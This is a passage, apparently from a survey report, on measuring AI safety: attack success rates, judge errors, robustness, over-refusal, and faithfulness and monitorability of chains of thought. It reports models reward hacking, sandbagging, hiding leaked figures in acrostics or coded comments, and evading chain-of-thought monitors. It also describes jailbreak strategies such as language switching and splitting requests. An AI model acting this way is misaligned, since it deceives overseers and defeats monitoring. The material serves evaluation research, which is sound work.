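False positives matter most for well-protected models. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The expected measured ASR is almost 6%, and about 85% of the counted successes are false positives. The correction is also sensitive to small errors in the FPR here. If the testers put it at 4% instead of 5%, their corrected rate would be about 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. It would be safer for people to check every answer the judge counts as a success, which is practical when there are few.

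False positives distort the attack success rate much more when a single success in many tries counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still be scored as failing on 98% of goals after 392 tries per goal. Real mistakes tend to recur on similar answers, so the effect would usually be smaller, but the simple correction above no longer works.

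### What a clean result proves

A red team that finds no failures can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was too small. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, but developers rarely apply it.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the requests in a category or to only half as many. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 items. If the model gives no harmful answers and the requests are independent, the odds on the higher rate change by a factor of

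(0.99 / 0.995)^520 ≈ 0.07.

Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. This fairly strong evidence is why Kaur disagrees with critics who treat safety benchmarks as nearly worthless.

A test of 520 requests with no failures barely distinguishes an attack success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. A model with a 0.1% rate would have no failures in 520 requests 59% of the time. Testers would need almost 3,000 requests to reduce that chance to 5%, and almost 30,000 if the rate were 0.01%.

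A failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 harmful answers to a million such requests, which could be far too many if the requests are for help with a mass-casualty weapon. Kaur concludes that no fixed benchmark of realistic size can rule out sufficiently rare failures, and that developers should rely on other evidence for those failures. In the meantime, developers could report the upper bound on the failure rate that a clean result establishes. With no failures in 520 independent tries, the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

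A single failure can also mean different things depending on the question. If testers can reproduce it, it is very strong evidence that the model is capable of the behaviour. But one failure in 520 tries is better evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% than for 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the test found a weakness and suggests it is uncommon.

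These calculations depend on the number of independent trials. Benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request, and the results for those versions are not independent. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the total number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions of each request and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 requests in total are equivalent to roughly 153 independent ones.

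Skilled human red-teaming should be counted by campaign rather than by message, because the tester adapts each message to the previous answer. A hundred such messages from one expert make up one trial. A second trial requires another tester who starts without knowing what the first one learned.

One campaign can still be stronger evidence than hundreds of benchmark questions if it usually breaks unsafe models and usually fails against acceptable ones. If a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure reduces the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would succeed against 90% of both, its failure leaves those odds unchanged. A high ASR alone therefore doesn't show that a red team can distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones.

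Testers can estimate the first of these rates with a positive control, a model they know to be unsafe. For example, they could run the same campaign on a version of the model without its safety training. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone first has to decide which models are acceptable. Kaur's figures of 90% and 10% are illustrations, and it isn't clear that any developer could yet supply real ones for a serious risk. A model that notices it is being tested may also behave better than the control did, and the red team's failure would then be weaker evidence than calculated.

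### Harmful text and added harm

Even a perfectly accurate ASR measures how often a model produces prohibited output, not how much harm the model adds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes red-team exercises for usually ending as soon as harmful text appears, without checking whether a person could use the text or could have found the same information through an ordinary web search.

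A red team could therefore score a success by getting a model to repeat a passage from a chemistry textbook. Conversely, a model might have an attack success rate of zero because it refuses every openly dangerous request, yet still help a would-be attacker by answering harmless-looking questions about faulty laboratory equipment.

Vaccaro and colleagues would measure the difference directly by comparing performance on a task in at least three conditions: people with the usual tools, such as a search engine; the AI alone; and people with the AI's help. The main result is the uplift ratio, U, which is people's performance with the AI divided by their performance without it. If 10% of novices succeed without the AI and 30% succeed with it, U is 3. The AI-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the AI's answer.

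The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead when few people succeed unaided. An increase from 1% to 3% and one from 30% to 90% both give a ratio of 3, although the second adds 30 times as many successes. If nobody succeeds without the model, U becomes infinite as soon as one person succeeds with it. The MIT researchers treat this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. In a study with 30 people per group, however, a single success could easily be luck, so the number of successes in each group matters more than the ratio.

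Studies like this are slow, and for ethical reasons participants have to work on safe substitutes for the dangerous task. Red-teaming is much quicker and remains a sensible way to test safeguards. But a fall in the ASR from 20% to 10% doesn't mean the danger has halved, because the remaining 10% might include the only answers a competent attacker needed.

### What developers publish

Developers' system cards generally don't contain enough detail for readers to make these checks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the red-team summaries as terse, with little about the methods and almost no way to reproduce the work. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and cases. None of the disclosures reported how strongly test items were related. Kaur plans to present the full audit separately,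 so this count is hard to check for now.

Red-teaming results from different developers can be hard to compare, as two older disclosures show. Google asked specialists whether early Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and found four responses that were more harmful than a standard refusal. Because Google measured accuracy and Anthropic measured harm relative to a refusal, a reader could not use the two results to decide which model was better protected.

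Anthropic's result is also harder to interpret than it looks. Four cases out of 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. On one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one response was harmful, the rate per response could have been from about 0.3% to 1.1%. That rate would matter most to users, because they receive individual responses.

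### The international standard in preparation

An international standard could require developers to report such details in the same way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are jointly developing one for red-teaming, project 42119-7, which they registered on 15 April 2025. Its published scope covers definitions, how to choose objectives and attacks, how to plan and run a red-team assessment, and how to document and report the findings (ISO/IEC, 2025). It applies to all types of AI systems, not only frontier models.

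ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 was still unpublished in late August 2026. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), a project page from the German standards institute DIN, still listed it as an "approved work item" (AWI). ISO and IEC plan to issue it as a technical specification that gives guidance. The specification's scope doesn't mention a common set of goals, a judge or a counting rule, so two developers could probably follow it and still publish ASRs that aren't comparable.

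In November 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published Part 2 of the series, an overview of testing AI systems that adapts existing software-testing standards to AI. A working group has also drafted Part 8, on systems that answer written prompts with text. ISO/IEC says Part 8 will include requirements as well as guidance, cover red-teaming and how to interpret results, and build on the unfinished red-teaming document. It may therefore be more useful than that document for comparing chatbots.

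### The minimum a comparable result needs

Developers can publish the missing information without waiting for ISO. Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for each category of harm, including several quantities that hardly anyone can estimate today. A shorter list based on the problems above would be enough to judge whether two ASRs are comparable.

| Field | What to publish |
|---|---|
| System | Exact version, settings, and which safeguards were on |
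| Success criteria | A written definition, with examples of borderline answers |
| Goals | The category of harm, the number of goals, where they came from, and how many are variants of one another |
| Attack conditions | The general type of attack, the attackers' skill, time and access, and whether they tuned the attack on the same goals |
| Trials | What counts as one trial, and the number of tries per goal |
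| Counting rule | One try, at least one success in K tries, or the best single attack |
| Counts | The exact numbers of successes and trials, in the same unit |
| Judge | Who or what judged the answers, with true and false positive rates for this system and this attack |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval that allows for related goals and errors by the judge |
| Controls | The result of repeating the plain request equally often, and the result on a model known to be unsafe |
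| Added harm | What people can do without the model, or a statement that nobody measured this |

A developer could publish these fields without revealing a working attack, because the exact requests, attacks and answers could stay under restricted access. If two developers tried each goal 50 times and kept the judge's verdict on every try, either could later work out its rate for one, ten or 50 tries, even if they had originally published rates for different numbers of tries.

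## Robustness metrics

Robustness is how well a stated property of a model holds under stated changes or pressures. These include deliberate attacks, which attack success rates measure, as well as clumsy wording, unfamiliar languages, long conversations and broken tools.

### Property, changes and degree

A claim that one model is more robust than another is incomplete without the property tested, the changes the testers made and the method they used to measure the resulting decline.

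An AI agent can be robust to some changes and not to others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, one for a general assistant and one for an airline's customer service desk. They made some of the agents' tools fail, changed the format of the data the tools returned, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models coped well with faulty tools and unfamiliar formats, but many did worse when only the wording had changed. The same agent could therefore look robust or fragile, depending on which of these results its developer published.

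Robustness rankings can also depend on how the drop in performance is measured. Suppose model A refuses 99% of dangerous requests in plain English and 96% after rewording, while model B's refusal rate falls from 80% to 76%. A looks more robust because its rate fell by three percentage points and B's fell by four. But A's failure rate quadrupled, from 1% to 4%, while B's rose by only a fifth, from 20% to 24%. B is more robust by relative increase in failures, though few people would prefer it because it still fails far more often.

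Robustness is also different from capability. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate after a change by its success rate before it, and cap the result at 1. An agent that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.80, and one that drops from 50% to 48% scores 0.96, although the second agent still solves far fewer tasks. The ratio is useful for measuring the effect of a change, but a buyer would also need the success rates.

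To measure robustness, testers choose a set of changes in advance and apply the same ones to every model. This makes comparisons fairer, but it can miss weaknesses that red-teamers would find, since they search for any change that makes a system fail and adapt as they go. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan combines the two approaches in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results launched in December 2026. Its tests use attacks from competitions in which people try to find new ones.

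### The average and the worst case

Average scores are a reasonable guide to a model's robustness to accidental changes in wording, because ordinary users don't look for the wording that works worst. For deliberate attacks, the worst case matters more. If one model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in nine languages and 45% in a tenth, while another refuses 88% in all ten, the first has the better average, 90% to 88%. But an attacker with translation software would use the tenth language.

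The worst case is harder to measure, partly because chance tends to push the lowest score below the true rate. If a model's true refusal rate is 90% in all ten languages, and testers send 100 requests in each, the lowest of the ten results will average about 85%. Testing more languages would lower that average further. Testers can avoid this error by repeating the test in the lowest-scoring language with new requests and publishing only the second result.

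The measured worst case also covers only the changes the testers tried. A 2023 part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks describes formal methods, which use mathematical proof to cover every input in a defined range, such as every version of a photograph within certain limits of brightness. Nobody can list every possible rewording of a request to a chatbot, so testers of language models have to rely on samples.

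### How much effort a failure takes

Any failure rate, including an attack success rate, depends on the number of attempts. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (Help Net Security, 2025) cites a figure from the International AI Safety Report that attackers succeeded about half the time when they got ten attempts. Testers can plot the failure rate against the number of attempts, and the curves for two models can cross. For example, if model A has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, and model B always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest, B has the higher failure rate after one or two attempts, but A does from the third onwards. After 50 attempts, A has failed on 64% of requests and B on 5%.

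Gray Swan reports chemical and biological misuse results as the chance of a break within one attempt. For prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model processes, it reports breaks within 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% on prompt injection therefore covers far more attempts than GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% on biological misuse, although the figures are similar.

Attack success rates also depend on the attackers' skill. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of these succeeded. Only 1,179 people had any success, averaging about 133 successful attempts each. The 2.8% rate therefore greatly overstates how often a typical participant succeeded and probably understates how often a skilled one did.

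Testers can also measure the time or money it takes to find the first serious failure. FAR.AI did this for four models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The non-profit collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones per model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity.

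| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | From random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

A cost is easier than a percentage to relate to a real attacker, and the gap between these models is too large to be an artifact of the method. But $14,200 is roughly what FAR.AI had spent when its search ended without success, so the true cost could be a little higher or a thousand times higher. Someone who invented a new technique might find a jailbreak for much less. The three-quarters threshold misses some failures, such as an attack that works on 70% of requests. If the cost includes the price of using the model, a cheap model would look weaker than an expensive one that resisted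 just as many attempts.

FAR.AI's definition of a serious failure depends on how many requests an attack unlocks, while the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for jailbreaks gives most weight to how much the attacker gains. A jailbreak that only helped someone flood a website with traffic would get a low rating, as Tom's Hardware explains, because people can already buy that service. What attackers can do without the jailbreak will change as other models and tools improve, so a rating of zero in 2026 may not mean the same as one in 2028. To compare two developers fairly, both would have to rate their jailbreaks at about the same time.

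### Other languages

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they choose a few with plenty of available text. An attacker can exploit this by translating a request, mixing two languages in one message, or writing a language in a different script so that a filter misses it but the model can still read it.

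Measuring robustness by the gap between a model's refusal rates in English and in another language can favour the less protected model. A model that refuses 70% of dangerous requests in both English and Swahili has no gap, while one that refuses 99% in English and 90% in Swahili has a gap of nine points but is much better protected in both languages.

Refusal rates also don't measure how useful the answers are. A model might answer a dangerous request in Telugu but write such poor Telugu, or get so much of the chemistry wrong, that the answer is useless. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants testers to check whether an answer would help an attacker, not just whether the model refused. It also recommends comparing the model's answers with what people could find by searching the web in the same language.

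Testers also need to know where a failure comes from. A Swahili request might get through because the model's training didn't work in Swahili, or because the product's filter was built for English. The Forum suggests testing the model and the product separately, since each failure would need a different fix.

Nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly. The Forum proposes full capability tests for a small group of high-priority languages, basic tests for a larger group, and a minimum level of safety for the rest. It would test jailbreaks in a wider range of languages, because attackers can use any language, even one few customers speak.

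### Long conversations

A model may refuse at first and give in after several follow-up questions. Anthropic published a paper on this problem on 13 November 2026. In one of its examples, described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having an AI model play the user and judging the complete conversation. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

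Under this rule, a model is more likely to fail longer conversations. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, the model will fail about 10% of conversations with five replies and 33% of those with 20. Developers would have to agree on the length before comparing results. The simulated user also adapts to the model's answers, so no two models get exactly the same test. A fixed script would make the test more uniform, but by the fourth message it might be responding to something the model never wrote.

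Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares single prompts with conversations for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco, which sells security products, used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in total. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the attack success rates for some of the models:

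| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro is easily the worst of the five on single prompts but comes third in conversations. If Cisco divided the conversations about evenly, each model had roughly 97, so the margin of error is up to ten points. That margin leaves the order of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in conversations uncertain, but it is too small to explain the 42-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Micro.

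Nova Micro's lower rate in conversations is surprising, because more messages should give an attacker more chances. The likely reason is that Cisco used different attacks in the two tests. The conversations used strategies such as role-play and splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, which Nova Micro may handle better than the tricks in the single prompts. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects the type of attack as well as the length of the exchange. Settings also mattered, since switching on reasoning cut Grok's rate in conversations to 43.5%.

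Cisco wants developers to review a model by hand if its failure rates on single prompts and on conversations differ by more than 15 points, as they did for eight of the 15 models. GPT-5.4 would need a review under this rule, but a model that failed on 60% of single prompts and 70% of conversations would not. A limit on the rates themselves would make more sense. Cisco's other suggestion, to publish a separate rate for each strategy, seems more useful because the best and worst models were about 80 to 89 points apart on every strategy.

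### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on every safeguard test described so far. Testers should therefore report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, next to any measure of how well safeguards work. Anthropic's paper gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would have an excellent refusal rate, but a person with suicidal thoughts may need a kind reply and directions to human help.

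Scale AI's benchmark *Fortress* (2025) gives each model a risk score for harmful answers and a separate over-refusal score for refusing harmless prompts. It contains more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, on weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless one. Scale AI ranks models by the risk score alone and shows the over-refusal score in brackets, so a model that refuses many harmless prompts could still rank first.

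A test for over-refusal needs harmless requests that a model might plausibly refuse. Nearly any model will explain how to bake bread, so a test made up of such questions would not reveal over-refusal. Questions about how a toxin affects the body or how a company can defend itself against a cyber attack are much better tests. In one of its system cards, Anthropic reports separate results for harmful and harmless requests and adds a more difficult version of each test.

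Small changes in over-refusal can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service gets a million requests, 100 of them dangerous, and a stricter filter raises refusals of the dangerous requests from 90% to 95% and refusals of harmless ones from 0.5% to 1.5%. The filter would stop five more dangerous answers and block about 10,000 more harmless ones. That would be justified if the five answers could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if they contained mild insults.

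### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row, if its runs are independent. Researchers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs that all have to succeed. The similarly named pass@k counts one success in k runs as enough, and would be almost 100% here.

An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task on every attempt has a 43% chance of solving a given task eight times in a row. An agent could also score 90% overall by always solving nine tasks out of ten and always failing the tenth. It would then succeed eight times in a row on 90% of tasks, and its users could learn not to give it the kind of task it fails.

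Rabanser and colleagues capture this difference with a measure of outcome consistency,

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks, p is the share of successful runs on a task, and the sum runs over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on each task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. With enough runs, the agent with a 90% chance on every task would score 0.64. An agent that failed everything would score a perfect 1, so the measure is only useful next to the success rate.

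The number of runs also affects the score. If the true chance of success is q and testers make K runs, the expected score for a task is (2q − 1)² + 4q(1 − q)/K. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 with the five runs that Rabanser and colleagues used, and 0.1 with ten. Two laboratories could therefore report different consistency scores for the same agent just because one did more runs.

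All 15 models had fairly low outcome consistency, and the smaller ones were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new releases, mostly in customer service. But the customer service results are based on only 26 tasks, because the researchers dropped 24 others that contained errors.

### Benchmarks that cover many developers

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one of the broadest attempts to measure the safety of models from different developers. It tests models in 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, according to the Frontier Model Forum. It grades a system by comparing its share of unsafe answers with that of reference models.

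A relative grade is easier to understand than a raw percentage, because few people know whether 1% unsafe answers is good. But a model's grade can change just because the reference does. If MLCommons replaced a reference that gives unsafe answers 2% of the time with one at 0.5%, a model at 1% would go from half the reference's rate to double it. Readers would need the raw percentages to compare grades from different years. Cisco also criticises AILuminate for relying on single prompts, an important limitation given how much Cisco's own rankings changed when it tested models in conversations.

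Gray Swan's tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google did much better on prompt injection, where attackers given 15 attempts broke Gemini 4 Argon less often than any other model. They broke Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases.

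The reward hacking score is an average over 25 scenarios, so it can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, as would one that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The first model would be dangerous only for people whose work resembled that scenario.

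Gray Swan keeps its test items private, as Scale AI did with DualChem. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it is also releasing 12 new safety benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection. Outsiders would find these benchmarks easier to trust if they could inspect a sample of the items, although Nvidia's involvement doesn't make the benchmarks wrong.

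### Whether one robustness number is possible

A single robustness score depends on how much weight each measure is given. In Cisco's figures, if single prompts and conversations count equally, Gemini 3 Pro has an average attack success rate of 45.7% and Nova Micro has 47.9%, so Gemini is slightly more robust. If conversations count for 60%, Gemini's average rises to 51.2% and Nova Micro's falls to 44.5%. The order changes when the weight on conversations passes about 52%, and the data do not determine whether 50% or 60% is the right weight.

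A combined score can also hide rare disasters, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They calculate a separate safety score by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits a severe breach (weight 1), such as leaking a customer's bank details, in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor breach (weight 0.25) in 4% of tasks.

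Claude Opus 4.6 has lower rates than Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Nova Micro in both of Cisco's columns, so it ranks ahead of them under any weighting. Of the five models in Cisco's table, only GPT-5.4 beats it on either measure. A publisher could list the models that no rival beats on every measure, which economists call the Pareto frontier. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* uses the same idea to find the riskiest models, those for which no other model is both more capable and less safe.

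This works well with two measures but less well with 17, because almost every model might then be best at something. Setting a minimum standard for each measure, depending on the use, would be more practical. For example, a company that wants an agent to read its email could reject any model that fails more than 5% of prompt injection tests, then choose among the rest by price and over-refusal. A hospital would set different limits, but both could use the same published results as long as the testers had not merged them into one score.

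## Explainability evaluations

Explainability evaluations test accounts of what caused a model's behaviour. An account may be the explanation the model gives its user, the chain of thought it writes before answering, or a researcher's description of what happens inside the network. Robustness tests measure whether behaviour changes under pressure, but they don't identify its cause.

People use "explainability" for three properties: whether an explanation satisfies its reader, whether it accurately describes what produced the output (faithfulness), and whether it helps an overseer predict what the model does (monitorability).

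### A satisfying explanation can be false

Suppose a woman with a sore knee asks a chatbot whether to rest or exercise, and it recommends exercise. She asks again in a new conversation, mentioning that she thinks rest is best. The chatbot now recommends rest and explains clearly how inflamed tissue heals. She finds the explanation helpful, and every sentence may be true, but it isn't faithful because it leaves out that her opinion changed the answer.

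To test satisfaction, researchers can ask users to rate explanations, including some they know are false. If users rate the false ones just as highly, good ratings are not evidence of accuracy. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change a possible cause of the model's behaviour themselves and check whether the explanation reports it. To test monitorability, they give the explanation to a monitor, usually another model, and count how often the monitor draws the right conclusion about the first model's behaviour.

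A model can be monitorable without being completely faithful. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text omits part of the calculation, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. OpenAI concentrates on monitorability because it considers complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or even impossible to measure.

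The existing standards documents are more general. NIST's four principles of explainable AI distinguish between explanations that are meaningful to their audience and those that accurately reflect how the system works. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification, covers objectives and approaches for explainability. Neither document provides a benchmark for comparing models.

### Hint tests

The usual test of faithfulness uses a hint. Testers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning includes the hint as a factor. They leave out cases where the model doesn't switch, because there is no influence to report.

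*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight model. The study used keyword searches to look for the hint in the model's reasoning and in its final answer.

| Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 |
| Yes | No | 5,820 |
| No | Yes | 48 |
| No | No | 1,236 |

The rate is (3,402 + 5,820) / 10,506, or 87.8%, for the reasoning and (3,402 + 48) / 10,506, or 32.8%, for the answers. A developer could therefore call the same models 88% or 33% faithful, depending on which text it counted. A user who saw only the answers would find no sign of the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

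Even the lower figure may be too high, because a keyword search counts any mention of the hint, including one that denies its influence. For example, a model may write "the professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then answer C because of the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs, and used language models to judge the less obvious cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint, in cases where it influenced their answers, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

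An earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figures are higher, but the two studies used different prompts and judges, so the difference doesn't show that models have become more honest. Rates also depend heavily on the kind of hint. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a benchmark with only harmful hints would give it a nearly perfect score.

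Judges are as much of a problem here as in red-teaming. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares a keyword search, a keyword search backed up by language models, and Claude Sonnet 4 as an independent judge. Young reports that the three methods gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, agreement between judges fell as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

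Testers can also count the wrong cases because a model sometimes picks the hinted answer by chance. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer, C, in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 runs with it. The hint probably caused only about 30 of those 50 answers, so a perfectly honest model would admit to using it about 30 times. A tester who expected 50 admissions would rate this model 60% faithful.

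Guan and colleagues encountered a version of this problem at OpenAI. During one training run, monitorability seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was being marked down for missing behavior that was mostly absent. OpenAI now runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. It uses 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the hint has a real effect and the other 12 to calculate the score. The Network similarly advises evaluators to keep tuning questions out of the evaluation set.

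*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to reconsider a step it got wrong, and the corrected step might then be the real reason for the new answer. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a lie. It is less persuasive when the hint points to a wrong answer, because the model then needs a bad argument to reach that answer, and an overseer would want to know where the argument came from.

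Testers can avoid the question of hints by editing the reasoning itself. In a study of Claude models that Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If a serious error in step three of ten doesn't change the answer, the steps probably weren't producing it. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others, so a single faithfulness score for a model would depend on the mix of tasks.

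### What happened to Astra's monitorability

On 3 September, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the clearest case so far of a developer publishing an unfavourable explainability result for its own flagship model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the three types of test behind this announcement. In an intervention test, OpenAI changes something, for example by adding a hint, and a monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took on a problem that has only a few possible solutions. In an outcome test, it has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

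OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0, because it clears nothing.

The monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. With the chain of thought alone, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also generally did worse on Astra when it had everything, but it did better on Astra when it had only the actions and outputs. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes empty.

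The size of the gap therefore depends on how testers match the models. At the same "medium" effort setting, Astra writes much less than Sol and looks much worse. When their chains of thought are equally long, the gap mostly closes at longer lengths, but not on every test. On health questions, a patient's opinion still shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning made them look independent of that opinion, as in the sore knee example. The choice of monitor could also matter, since Sol may follow its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's.

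A model can score better because it is worse at hiding what it does. In one test, Sol and Astra both secretly leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them with subtle methods such as acrostics, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. This made Astra easier to catch from its actions, but OpenAI found no sign that it was trying less hard to hide the leak.

OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request, for example by avoiding certain words. High controllability is a bad sign because the model might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text. With chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. The UK's AI Security Institute also found Astra more controllable in its own test, but its figures were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, so even this fairly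 simple property has no standard measure yet. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI told it to.

The institute also found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, although some of those problems may have been in its training data. The institute had limited time, didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and drew no conclusion about how well the model can be monitored overall. OpenAI released Astra anyway because other tests showed that it respected security and safety limits more often than Sol. That is a reasonable consideration, but overseers who can see less of what a model is doing should also be less confident that it is behaving well.

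### Altering the mechanism

Researchers can also try to explain a model by studying its internal activity. To add 27 and 15, a person carries a one from the units column to the tens. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain pattern of activity in a model represents this carried one. If the claim is right, removing the pattern should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Removing an equally large but unrelated pattern should leave the answer at 42. This control matters because almost any serious damage to a network will produce wrong answers.

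*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, uses this kind of test on Claude models. The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates the activity at an intermediate layer of the network into words the model is inclined to say now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

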